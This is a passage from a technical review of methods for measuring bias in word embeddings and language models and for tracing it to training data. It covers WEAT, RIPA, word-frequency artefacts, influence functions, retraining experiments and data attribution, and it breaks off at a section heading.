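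The p-values make the example look more damaging than it is. Two target words allow only two arrangements, so a p-value of zero is possible only if the count leaves out the original arrangement. If the count includes it, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2, and no result of this kind could be significant. The reversal may also be partly real, since people use "feminine" and "woman" in different kinds of sentences.

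Caliskan and colleagues used at least six target words in each set, so their results do not have the extreme form of this fault. The example is mainly an argument against short word lists.

### One measure for the corpus and the embedding

As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word w and a pair of words x and y, such as "she" and "he", it is

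RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

The formula measures how far w lies along the direction from y to x, without dividing by the length of w. With several pairs, the formula uses the main direction that their differences share.

The advantage of RIPA is that one can also work out what it should be from the corpus alone. If the fit to the PMI table is perfect, subtracting the product for y from the product for x cancels log k and leaves PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y). That difference is the logarithm of the ratio that came to four for "nurse" in the invented corpus, so

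RIPA(w) = C × log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

The factor C depends on x and y but not on w:

C = (1/√λ) / √(α − csPMI(x, y)), where csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

λ and α are constants of the embedding. The term csPMI comes from *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, which links it to the distance between two words. If x and y hardly ever occur together, C is small, so RIPA does not become large just because x and y are far apart.

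RIPA has no test of statistical significance because an association is less likely to be due to chance if the words occur together often, and the embedding alone does not contain those counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the WEAT's notion of significance "disingenuous" for the same reason.

### How "nurse" became more female

The researchers trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and computed each word's association twice, once from the embedding and once from the counts. They used ten word pairs, including "woman"/"man" and "mary"/"john". Negative numbers in the table indicate a female association, and the last column gives the change in strength regardless of direction. The averages for the three groups also ignore direction.

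| | In the corpus | In the embedding | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 | +0.462 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 | +0.858 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 | +0.795 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 | −0.077 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 | +0.099 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 | +0.225 |
| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 | −0.204 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
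| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| 200 other words, chosen at random | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

The random words, which Ethayarajh and colleagues treat as neutral, hardly changed on average, although individual words such as "ballpark" did. The stereotyped words became much more gendered, and "nurse" became more than five times as female as in the corpus. Taken at face value, the counts account for a little over half of the average score of a stereotyped word, and for less than a fifth of the score of "nurse".

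The word "architect" leans slightly female in the corpus but male in the embedding, so someone who saw only the embedding would report a stereotype that the direct counts contradict.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the growth to second-order similarity, which brings words closer together because they appear near the same words, as "Toronto" and "Melbourne" do. "Nurse" can likewise move towards "she" because both appear near "midwife", even if they do so in different sentences.

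In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) found that the neighbours contributing most to the association of "nurse" with women in another Wikipedia embedding were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". Those that shifted it towards men included "enlisted", "surgeon" and "electrician". They consider words such as "nursing" irrelevant to gender and a source of error. Their scores from direct co-occurrence matched employment figures better than the second-order similarity scores did. The direct scores also made "nurse" and "housekeeper" look more female relative to other words, so second-order similarity does not inflate every score on every scale.

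Embeddings can pick up even more remote connections. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, invented a vocabulary in which certain words shared no neighbours, but their neighbours had neighbours in common. Skip-gram placed these words at an average distance of 0.0, as if they were identical, compared with 0.79 for words with no connection. A plain PMI table gave 1.0 in both cases. A similar effect appears with real text. According to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" remain after researchers remove the pairs of male and female counterparts from the data.

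Second-order similarity still comes from the text. Wikipedia contains sentences that put "nurse" near "midwife" and "midwife" near "she", just as it contains sentences that put "nurse" near "she". The embedding amplifies the association relative to direct counts, but a measure that included shared neighbours might show less amplification. The comparison does rule out inferring from a score of −1.047 that the corpus mentions nurses with women that much more often than with men.

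The choice of words may also explain part of the growth. The 68 stereotyped words come from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues found by searching an embedding, so the list over-represents words that look gendered in embeddings.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

To compute the corpus column, Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that every word's neighbour list is its own list multiplied by λ. They set λ to 1 and estimated α as −1. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) objects that the first assumption would give every word's PMI with itself the same sign, while in real corpora some are positive and some negative. It also argues that csPMI has no evident meaning and that a typical embedding is far too small to reproduce the table without error.

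The objection about error weakens the interpretation of RIPA more than it weakens the comparison, which uses a perfect embedding only as a benchmark. The objection about neighbour lists affects the benchmark itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues state explicitly in a revised version of their paper that the step from a word's own list to its neighbour list must preserve the words' relative positions. Their 2018 paper reports a correlation of just over 0.50 between csPMI and the quantity the theory ties it to, so the theory holds only roughly.

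Wrong constants could make the whole corpus column too large or too small, but they would rescale stereotyped and random words alike. They could therefore hardly explain why stereotyped words grew by more than three quarters while random words stayed the same. This makes the difference between the groups more trustworthy than the exact figure for "nurse".

### Analogies that exclude the unbiased answer

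Analogies, the most famous evidence of bias in embeddings, have a simpler problem. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", the usual program subtracts "man" from "doctor", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the program is not allowed to return any of the three words in the question. It cannot answer "doctor". They lifted the restriction and repeated some well-known queries on the Google News embedding:

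| Query | Restricted answer | Unrestricted answer |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Neither version of the search is a good test for bias, so the right-hand column does not show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the restriction, the program answers "king" when asked which word is to "woman" as "king" is to "man", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%. The unrestricted search would miss most biases because the nearest word is usually one already in the question.

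Bolukbasi and colleagues' search for pairs leaves fewer choices to the researcher, but it scores a pair of identical words as zero, so it too would almost never return "doctor" for both sexes. Its results also depend on the settings. For "doctor", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a smaller vocabulary, "gynecologist" with a larger one, and "doctors" with a stricter limit on how far apart the two words could be. "Computer programmer" was the 57,255th most common entry and the search covered only the top 50,000, so the pair in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper did not come from this search.

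People also choose which questions to ask and which answers to print. Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported that "black" is to "criminal" as "caucasian" is to "police". They had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round, so they had actually found the reverse, and they corrected the mistake in later versions. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce another of their examples, in which "muslim" led to "warzone", "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average among the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues had people judge their analogies, but the instructions gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, which may have made the judges more likely to mark similar pairs as stereotypes.

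Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies as evidence of human biases in embeddings, but they do not deny that these biases exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues' scores for single occupations do not depend on searching for analogies.

### Associations in shuffled text

Word frequency distorts scores for single words too. Valentini and colleagues made five randomly shuffled copies of English Wikipedia, each with all 1.7 billion tokens, and trained skip-gram and GloVe on each. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so no occupation had any real connection to women or men in the text.

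Both methods still found gender bias. Common words leaned male, and with GloVe, rare words leaned female. Embeddings tend to put words of similar frequency close together, and the male words on the list are mostly more common than the female ones. The PMI measure showed only a slight lean towards men, about the same for common and rare words.

A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), removed sentences containing "he" at random until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. Random removal leaves the remaining uses of "he" in the same mix of contexts, so the associations in the text should stay the same. With GloVe, the measured associations changed drastically. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", while "lioness" looked more male than "wrestler". Comparisons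 of "african" with "european" and of "rich" with "poor" had the same problem. The researchers also trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 combinations of method and settings, to test whether the choice of settings explained the link with frequency, and the link appeared in every combination.

As a remedy, they suggest choosing attribute words of similar frequency, or copying documents until the frequencies match. Both are hard with long word lists.

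These results cast doubt on some earlier findings. In Garg and colleagues' embeddings, even occupations held equally by men and women were closer to male words, perhaps partly because male words are more frequent. Frequency may also help explain why Lauscher and Glavaš found a bias against African American names with GloVe, the method that frequency distorts most, but not with two other methods.

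The link between gender associations and employment is less likely to result from the way word frequency distorts embeddings. If it did, it should have been much weaker with PMI, but Valentini and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 with PMI and 0.71 with both skip-gram and GloVe.

### Rare names and racial attitudes

Word frequency can also make a WEAT score look like a measure of racism. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained one embedding on a sample from all the areas, then continued training it on 500,000 tweets from each area in turn. For each area, they measured how close African American names were to unpleasant words and averaged the results of five runs.

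People in areas with higher scores showed more bias on the IAT and said they felt warmer towards white than towards black Americans, with correlations of 0.23 in both cases. The associations held after the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population and region. On their own, these results might suggest that an area's prejudice shows in its tweets.

Some results pointed the other way, however, with white survey respondents in higher-scoring areas showing less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action. Van Loon and colleagues then added one more variable, the share of the names on the test's lists that were African American. None of the links remained significant, and the one with the IAT fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

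Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings group rare words together, so rare names end up near negative words. African American names are rare on Twitter where few black people live, which raises the WEAT score whatever the tweets express. The racial make-up of an area is also related to its residents' attitudes, which produces the correlation.

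The WEAT added no reliable information about attitudes beyond a simple count of names. This does not prove that prejudice had no effect on the scores, because if an area's make-up influences both its attitudes and its tweets, adjusting for name frequency may also remove part of a real link.

Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, had similar trouble with 500,000 articles from 47 American news outlets. The usual combination of WEAT and word2vec did not produce the differences between liberal and conservative outlets that they expected from psychological research. Methods designed for rare words and small corpora came closer but still did not match those expectations. But the expectations came largely from studies of liberal and conservative people, and may not hold for what the outlets print.

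### The same tests without an embedding

One way to check whether the WEAT results are artefacts is to run the tests on the text itself. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, did this with about 67 million tokens from a cleaned version of Common Crawl. They replaced the cosine with PMI for words up to five places apart, and in a second analysis with a measure of shared neighbours. Some of the effect sizes were as follows, with asterisks for those that were not significant:

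| Association tested | Direct co-occurrence | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.33 | 0.25* |
| White names pleasant, African American names unpleasant (39 names each) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 0.34* | 1.71 |

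Nine of the ten associations were significant in direct co-occurrence and five in shared neighbours. Most of them were therefore already in the text before compression.

The direct counts also show details that a single WEAT score does not. Men's names occurred equally often with career words and family words, while women's names occurred more often with family words, so the association of men with careers came entirely from how people write about women. In the largest test of race, both white and African American names occurred more often with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, but the test still found a bias because the difference was larger for white names.

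Rarity could contribute there too. Apsel and Jones set every negative PMI to zero, and a name that never appears near a given word also scores zero, which happens often with rare names. White names scored higher than African American names with both pleasant and unpleasant words, as expected if the African American names were rarer in the corpus. More zeros would also shrink the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words for African American names, even if people wrote about both groups in the same way.

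## Changing the corpus and training again

An association can appear in both a corpus and a model even if the text did not cause the model's bias. The learning program can also produce bias, as the experiments with shuffled copies of Wikipedia showed. The most direct test is to remove or alter part of the text, retrain the model and measure the bias again. If nothing else changes, and the bias falls by more than it usually varies between training runs, the removed or altered text was one of its causes.

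This test takes a lot of computation. An archive of *The New York Times* from 1987 to 2007 contains 1.4 million articles, so removing them one at a time would take 1.4 million training runs. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates the result of each removal with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

### Estimating a removal

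Training looks for the numbers θ that give the lowest average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training examples. Without one of the examples, the lowest point is in a slightly different place. If z is the removed example and n the number of examples, the estimate is

θ without z ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on z changes as each number in θ increases. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated shift larger in directions where the curve is flat, because moving θ in those directions barely raises the average loss on the other examples.

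Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, the probability that a nurse is called "she", and the model learns it from 100 sentences, 70 with "she" and 30 with "he". The loss is (θ − 1)² for a sentence with "she" and θ² for one with "he", and the average loss is lowest at θ = 0.7. For one of the "she" sentences, the gradient is 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6. The curvature of the average loss is 2, so removing that sentence should change θ to about 0.7 + (1/100) × (−0.6/2) = 0.697. Training again on the other 99 sentences gives 69/99, which also rounds to 0.697.

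A GloVe embedding of the newspaper archive involves about 86 million numbers, so H would have 86 million rows and as many columns. Brunet and colleagues instead calculated the shift in each word's numbers separately, treating everything else as fixed, which required a table of only 200 rows and 200 columns. For each article, they recalculated the numbers only for words that appeared both in the article and in the WEAT's word lists. The resulting change in the effect size was their estimate of the article's contribution to the bias.

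They did this for the newspaper archive and for 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. One test measured whether science words were closer to male words than arts words were, and the other was the familiar test of musical instruments and weapons. The newspaper archive scored 1.14 on the science and arts test.

The researchers checked the estimates by removing articles from the corpus. A single article's effect is too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs, so they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles and trained five new embeddings on each reduced corpus. In all four combinations of corpus and test, the predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the results (r² ≥ 0.985). Of the 40 sets chosen for their predicted influence, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

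Removing the influential articles also reduced bias in a different embedding method, word2vec. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, under 1% of the corpus, cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11, and the embedding solved analogies about as well as before. With GloVe, removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, was enough to reverse the score.

It would be wrong to conclude that 0.07% of the newspaper contained all of the bias. The researchers could also choose articles whose removal made the bias stronger, as these results for science and arts in Simple English Wikipedia show:

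| Articles removed | Chosen to lower the score | Chosen to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the score reversed. Most articles have almost no effect on the score, but many raise it a little and many others lower it, and these effects partly cancel out. Removing 1% of the articles from one side can reverse the score, and removing 1% from the other can nearly double it.

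### Obituaries and a glass ceiling

Brunet and colleagues listed the 50 newspaper articles with the most influence on the science and arts score. An obituary, "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory", contributed most to the bias, followed by a report about a gunman in Iowa. The list also included obituaries of three other male astronomers and a report on the election of 60 new members to the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men.

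None of these titles suggests contempt for women, and an obituary that calls a male astronomer "he" is accurate. The articles raise the score because they put male words near scientific ones. The text caused the bias in the embedding, but it need not be prejudiced to do so.

The articles may still reflect unfairness. Perhaps the Academy overlooked women who deserved election, or the newspaper's editors thought fewer women worth an obituary. Deleting the articles would correct neither fault and would make the archive a worse record of who the astronomers were.

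The article with the second-largest effect in the other direction was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about differences in pay and recognition. This report on sexism made the embedding look less sexist because it mentioned women alongside astronomy. Three of the six articles that lowered the score most were about estrogen or hormone therapy, presumably because they mentioned women alongside scientific studies, though such mentions have little to do with women as scientists.

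Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones. A search of the archive for sentences with both "he" and "physics" would have missed them. A simpler method based on direct co-occurrence was correspondingly weak. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles it ranked highest lowered the score by 4%, while removing the ten that the influence functions ranked highest lowered it by 40%.

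The list includes so many astronomers because of the words in the test and how they are weighted. "Astronomy" was the rarest of its eight science words, and "hers" the rarest of its eight female words. Removing a few articles moves rare words much further than common ones, and word frequency accounted for about 83% of the differences in how far the test's words moved. The WEAT gives each word in a word list the same weight, so a few articles about astronomy can matter as much as thousands about science in general. If the test had used "biology" instead of "astronomy", the most influential articles might have been about deceased biologists.

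Brunet and colleagues warn that this makes the WEAT easy to manipulate. A publisher could make a corpus pass the test by deleting a few articles that contain the rarest words.

### Sentence pairs and swapped pronouns

Modern language models do not give each word one fixed list of numbers, so researchers often test them with pairs of sentences instead. A pair in the CrowS-Pairs benchmark consists of "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The model calculates the probability of each sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities, so Yahia and colleagues divide the logarithm of the probability by the length of the sentence in bytes, which in English is roughly its number of characters. The model favours the stereotype if

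log P(stereotyped) / length > log P(other) / length

and its score is the percentage of pairs for which this holds. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference. The size of the preference does not count, so a model that found every stereotyped sentence very slightly more probable would score 100%. StereoSet, a similar benchmark, adds a meaningless third sentence, such as "The chess player was fox", to check that the model can tell sense from nonsense. Researchers dispute how well such pairs measure bias, but the scores are at least easy to compute for a model that cannot yet answer questions.

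In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used CrowS-Pairs in a retraining experiment. They had trained 16 models, with between 70 million and 12 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), on public text. They had saved each model at 154 points and kept the text in a fixed order, so they could return to a late point and finish the training on altered text. For the last 7% or 21% of training, they changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones. The models' preference for stereotyped sentences about gender fell at every size they tested, and fell most in the larger models.

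This experiment changes the corpus much less than removing whole articles does. The topics, opinions and quality of the writing stay the same, and so does any hostility, since an insult aimed at "him" becomes one aimed at "her". The score fell even though the researchers removed no prejudiced sentences, so the pronouns themselves must have been part of the cause.

### Bias during training

Yahia and colleagues tracked bias from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. They scored more than 780 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Most came from projects that publish their training data, such as Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The collection included ten models trained with different random seeds and 25 trained on different mixtures of text, which the researchers call data recipes.

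Bias appeared early in training. In one run of an OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of the way through training. Yahia and colleagues place the steepest rise within the first 6.82% of pretraining, after which the scores stayed fairly level. Over the same period, the model also became much better at predicting the last word of a passage, and this ability correlated with the CrowS-Pairs score at 0.89 or more across the checkpoints. The correlation is weak evidence of a link, because any two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate.

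A comparison with the corpus is more informative. One pair contrasts "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with a version about diligent people. For each pair, the researchers took a sample of the model's own corpus and computed the difference between two PMIs:

PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

Two words count as occurring together here if they are within 40 words of each other. The larger the difference, the more the model tended to favour the stereotype, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training but consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, on both benchmarks.

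This links the model's preferences to particular word combinations in its corpus. But nobody altered the corpus, so the link is only a correlation, and a PMI score cannot show whether the text was prejudiced.

The untrained model also shows that a model that has learned no bias won't necessarily score 50%. It favoured the stereotype in 57% of the pairs about gender and 21% of those about religion, although it had learned nothing. An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, so its choices probably depend on how the words split into tokens. After 20,000 steps, the scores were 63% for gender and 41% for religion. Training had nearly doubled the rate at which the model favoured religious stereotypes, but someone who saw only the 41% might conclude that it resisted them.

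### Seeds and data recipes

The scores of the ten models that differed only in their seed varied by 19.44 points on physical appearance and 3.94 overall, probably in large part because physical appearance has only 72 pairs, while the overall score uses 1,677. With 72 pairs, 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. By chance alone, a score from 72 pairs would vary about √(1,677/72) = 4.8 times as much as one from 1,677 pairs, and the observed ratio was 4.9. The score for gender, which has 320 pairs, varied by 4.38 points.

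Stereotypes about appearance may therefore be no more sensitive to the random seed than others are. Either way, a difference of ten points between two models on one small category can easily arise by chance in training, and a researcher who trains only one model per corpus cannot tell whether it did.

The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by up to 7.75 points across the 25 recipes, about twice as much as it varied across seeds, although the seed comparison used smaller models. The lowest score, 52.00%, came from training on the 3% of documents in the DCLM-Baseline corpus that a filter rated most educational. Training on the top 10% gave 55.40%, and training on the whole corpus gave 59.15%. StereoSet scores fell in the same order, which makes this one of the more convincing effects in the study.

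Other changes had less effect than one might expect, including the removal of Reddit, a discussion site that many people would suspect of supplying a model's prejudices. Leaving it out of Dolma, the open corpus behind the early OLMo models, changed the overall score from 56.17% to 56.29% on CrowS-Pairs and from 60.97% to 60.40% on StereoSet. The gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but the race scores moved in opposite directions.

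Mixing two corpora did not always give a score between those of the two. These are the results for mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

On StereoSet, the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than either corpus alone. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that adding more of one corpus does not keep moving the score in one direction. But the same models' CrowS-Pairs scores rise steadily. Each figure also has a margin of error of about plus or minus two points, and each recipe had only one seed, so the peak at 75% could well be due to chance.

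### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Post-training only modestly changed the models' preference for stereotyped sentences. For sentences about professions, the preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and by 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

They then added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the preference, and restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought it back. The same places in the network mattered before and after post-training. States copied from the base model into the post-trained one restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own.

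For OLMo 2, this comparison took some investigation because the developers had not made the assistant from the published base model. The weights of the two base models had almost nothing in common, so anyone who compared the published versions would have attributed differences between the base models to post-training.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence does not quite establish this. The benchmarks measure which of two given sentences a model assigns the higher probability, whereas post-training mostly aims to change what an assistant writes in response to a request. An assistant could assign "lazy" a higher probability than the alternative and still decline to call Italians lazy. The models in this comparison were also tiny by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their recipes also show how hard it is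 to predict the effect of a change in the pretraining data.

### Training on chosen sources

Researchers can also train the same kind of model on different sources instead of removing text. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this with BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They trained it from scratch in four sizes, with one set of models trained on Wikipedia, another on Common Crawl and a third on both.

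Which source looked worse depended on the measure. The researchers first compared the probabilities the models gave to "he" and "she" in sentences about 28 occupations. The gender gap grew slightly with model size when the models were trained on Wikipedia, but seemed to shrink when they were trained on Common Crawl. The researchers then had the models complete sentences about roughly 50 groups. The models trained on Common Crawl used negative words such as "stupid" and "sick" more often, and produced sentences such as "Muslim people are dangerous".

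The corpora differed in matching ways. Common Crawl's sentences about nearly every group were more negative than Wikipedia's, but masculine pronouns appeared near "professor" and "teacher" significantly more often in Wikipedia. Wikipedia has editors who remove abuse, but most of its biographies are about men. A less hostile corpus can therefore produce stronger gender stereotypes, much as the astronomers' obituaries did. Training lasted only 8,000 steps and the gender trends were slight, so the Wikipedia result needs repeating with more seeds.

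Fine-tuning, or continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of texts, takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued training two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and Reddit. To avoid creating hateful models, they first removed text that an automatic filter classified as hateful.

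They measured the result with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. They had RoBERTa fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's side. The largest shift they highlight came from left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side.

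Most shifts were much smaller. On average, text from Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's original leaning is hard to alter, perhaps because the new corpora were small compared with the original one. If so, fine-tuning experiments probably understate the effect that the same kind of text can have when it makes up a large part of the pretraining corpus.

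Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, studied individual stereotypes. They fine-tuned five models on 4,354 articles each from *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart, then had the models complete questions such as "Why are police officers so ___?" To find the words most typical of a group, they divided each word's probability in the question about that group by its probability in the same question with the group left blank.

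Some associations changed after training on only about 1,000 articles. RoBERTa's words for the police included "cold", "deadly" and "inept" after it was trained on *The New Yorker*, and "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional" after it was trained on Fox News. After training on Reuters, BERT produced "hacking" as the completion to a question about what Russia is good at. It also reproduced fewer common human stereotypes.

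These examples are weak evidence about the newspapers. The words "deadly" and "hacking" could come from accurate reports of shootings and cyberattacks, and Choenni and colleagues warn that they picked out a few interesting cases. Training on fewer articles also did not always change a model less. The text is not the only influence on a model, since the smaller and larger versions of a model learned from the same data but showed little or no correlation in the emotions they linked with each group.

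### Finding the responsible examples

A developer who sees a biased answer may want to know which training documents produced it. Methods that estimate this are known as data attribution, and influence functions are among the most prominent. For a training example z and an output z′, the usual score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last two terms are the shift in θ given by the earlier formula, apart from the factor 1/n. Multiplying them by the gradient for z′ estimates how that shift would affect the output. A high score means that without z, the model would have assigned the output a lower probability.

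The mathematics fits large language models less well than it fits embeddings. It assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, at a point where the loss can be flat or curve downwards. H is also far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that scores for a single output tend to favour documents that merely share its wording. They instead calculate each example's influence on a direction inside the model that represents a general trait, such as "evil". They tested this by fine-tuning models on data that was half harmless and half harmful (including bad medical advice), then training again without the highest-scoring examples. The retrained models behaved less badly, and the new scores worked better than ordinary influence functions. A similar experiment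 with a social stereotype would be valuable.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some methods use gradients, some use a model's internal states, and others use similarity of meaning or shared words. Methods of different kinds agreed little on how to rank the training data, so two developers using different kinds of methods to investigate the same biased answer could blame different documents.

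Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions single out examples that contain the property being studied. They chose a property, such as the use of words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. They then trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing that property. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were probably its source, and a good attribution method should find them.

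Removing the relevant sentences usually worked for grammar. In a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, taking out the sentences with words like "anymore" lowered the model's accuracy on such words from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Facts were harder to remove. For each fact the model had learned, the researchers took out every sentence they could find that mentioned both things the fact links, such as Poland and its capital, Warsaw. Accuracy on a set of facts well covered by Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

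The researchers then ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". They examined the top ten for each, using only cases where removal had made a difference. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction being tested. For reflexive pronouns, the figure was at most 30%, although a simple search for matching words found sentences containing them every time. For facts learned from Wikipedia, it was at most 26%.

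Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

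Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and a single seed, and they did not test social bias. They also chose properties that should depend on identifiable sentences, whereas a link between nurses and women is probably spread much more widely across the corpus. If influence functions traced such a link to a set of documents, those documents might well mention neither nurses nor women. To show that the documents caused the bias, researchers would still have to train the model again without them. They would also have to read the documents to determine whether the text was prejudiced.

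## Comparing a model with a corpus that can be searched

Comparing a model's output with its training corpus is cheaper than retraining the model. Researchers measure an association in both and compare the results. They can do this only if the developer has published the corpus and someone has built a search tool that can handle it. One such tool, WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), covers Dolma, the corpus used to train the early OLMo language models, and LAION, a collection of captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

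A model has amplified an association if the association is stronger in the model than in its corpus on the same measure, as it was for "nurse" and women in Ethayarajh and colleagues' embedding. The result of this comparison depends a good deal on the formula, the baseline and the way of counting.

### Amplified compared with what?

Suppose that 30% of a corpus's gendered mentions of some occupation are female, and that a model trained on the corpus makes the person a woman in 20% of its outputs. A common formula compares how far each share lies from an even split:

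amplification = |output share − 50| − |corpus share − 50|

Here that is 30 − 20, so the model has amplified the bias by 10 points. A simpler formula subtracts the corpus share from the output share and gives −10, because women's share is 10 points lower in the outputs. The two formulas have opposite signs for an occupation that leans male and the same sign for one that leans female. If the outputs were 70% female, the first formula would give 20 − 20 = 0, even though the bias had reversed.

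The baseline need not be the corpus. Many studies use the workforce, and then the same outputs can get any verdict:

| Baseline | Women's share | Outputs at 20% female |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 30% | amplify the bias by 10 points |
| Workforce, first case | 45% | amplify it by 25 points |
| Workforce, second case | 20% | match it |
| Workforce, third case | 10% | reduce it by 10 points |

Comparing a model's outputs with its training corpus shows what the model did with its data, while comparing them with the workforce shows how far the data and the model together depart from reality. The workforce comparison doesn't require access to the corpus, so researchers can also use it on closed models. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) compared four closed models with US labour statistics for 45 occupations. Relative to the workforce, GPT-4o leaned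 male on one task and female on another. For an occupation that is exactly half female, the paper's fitted lines estimate that the model would choose a female pronoun about 40% of the time when completing a sentence, but about 85% of the time when picking the likelier of two finished sentences.

### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

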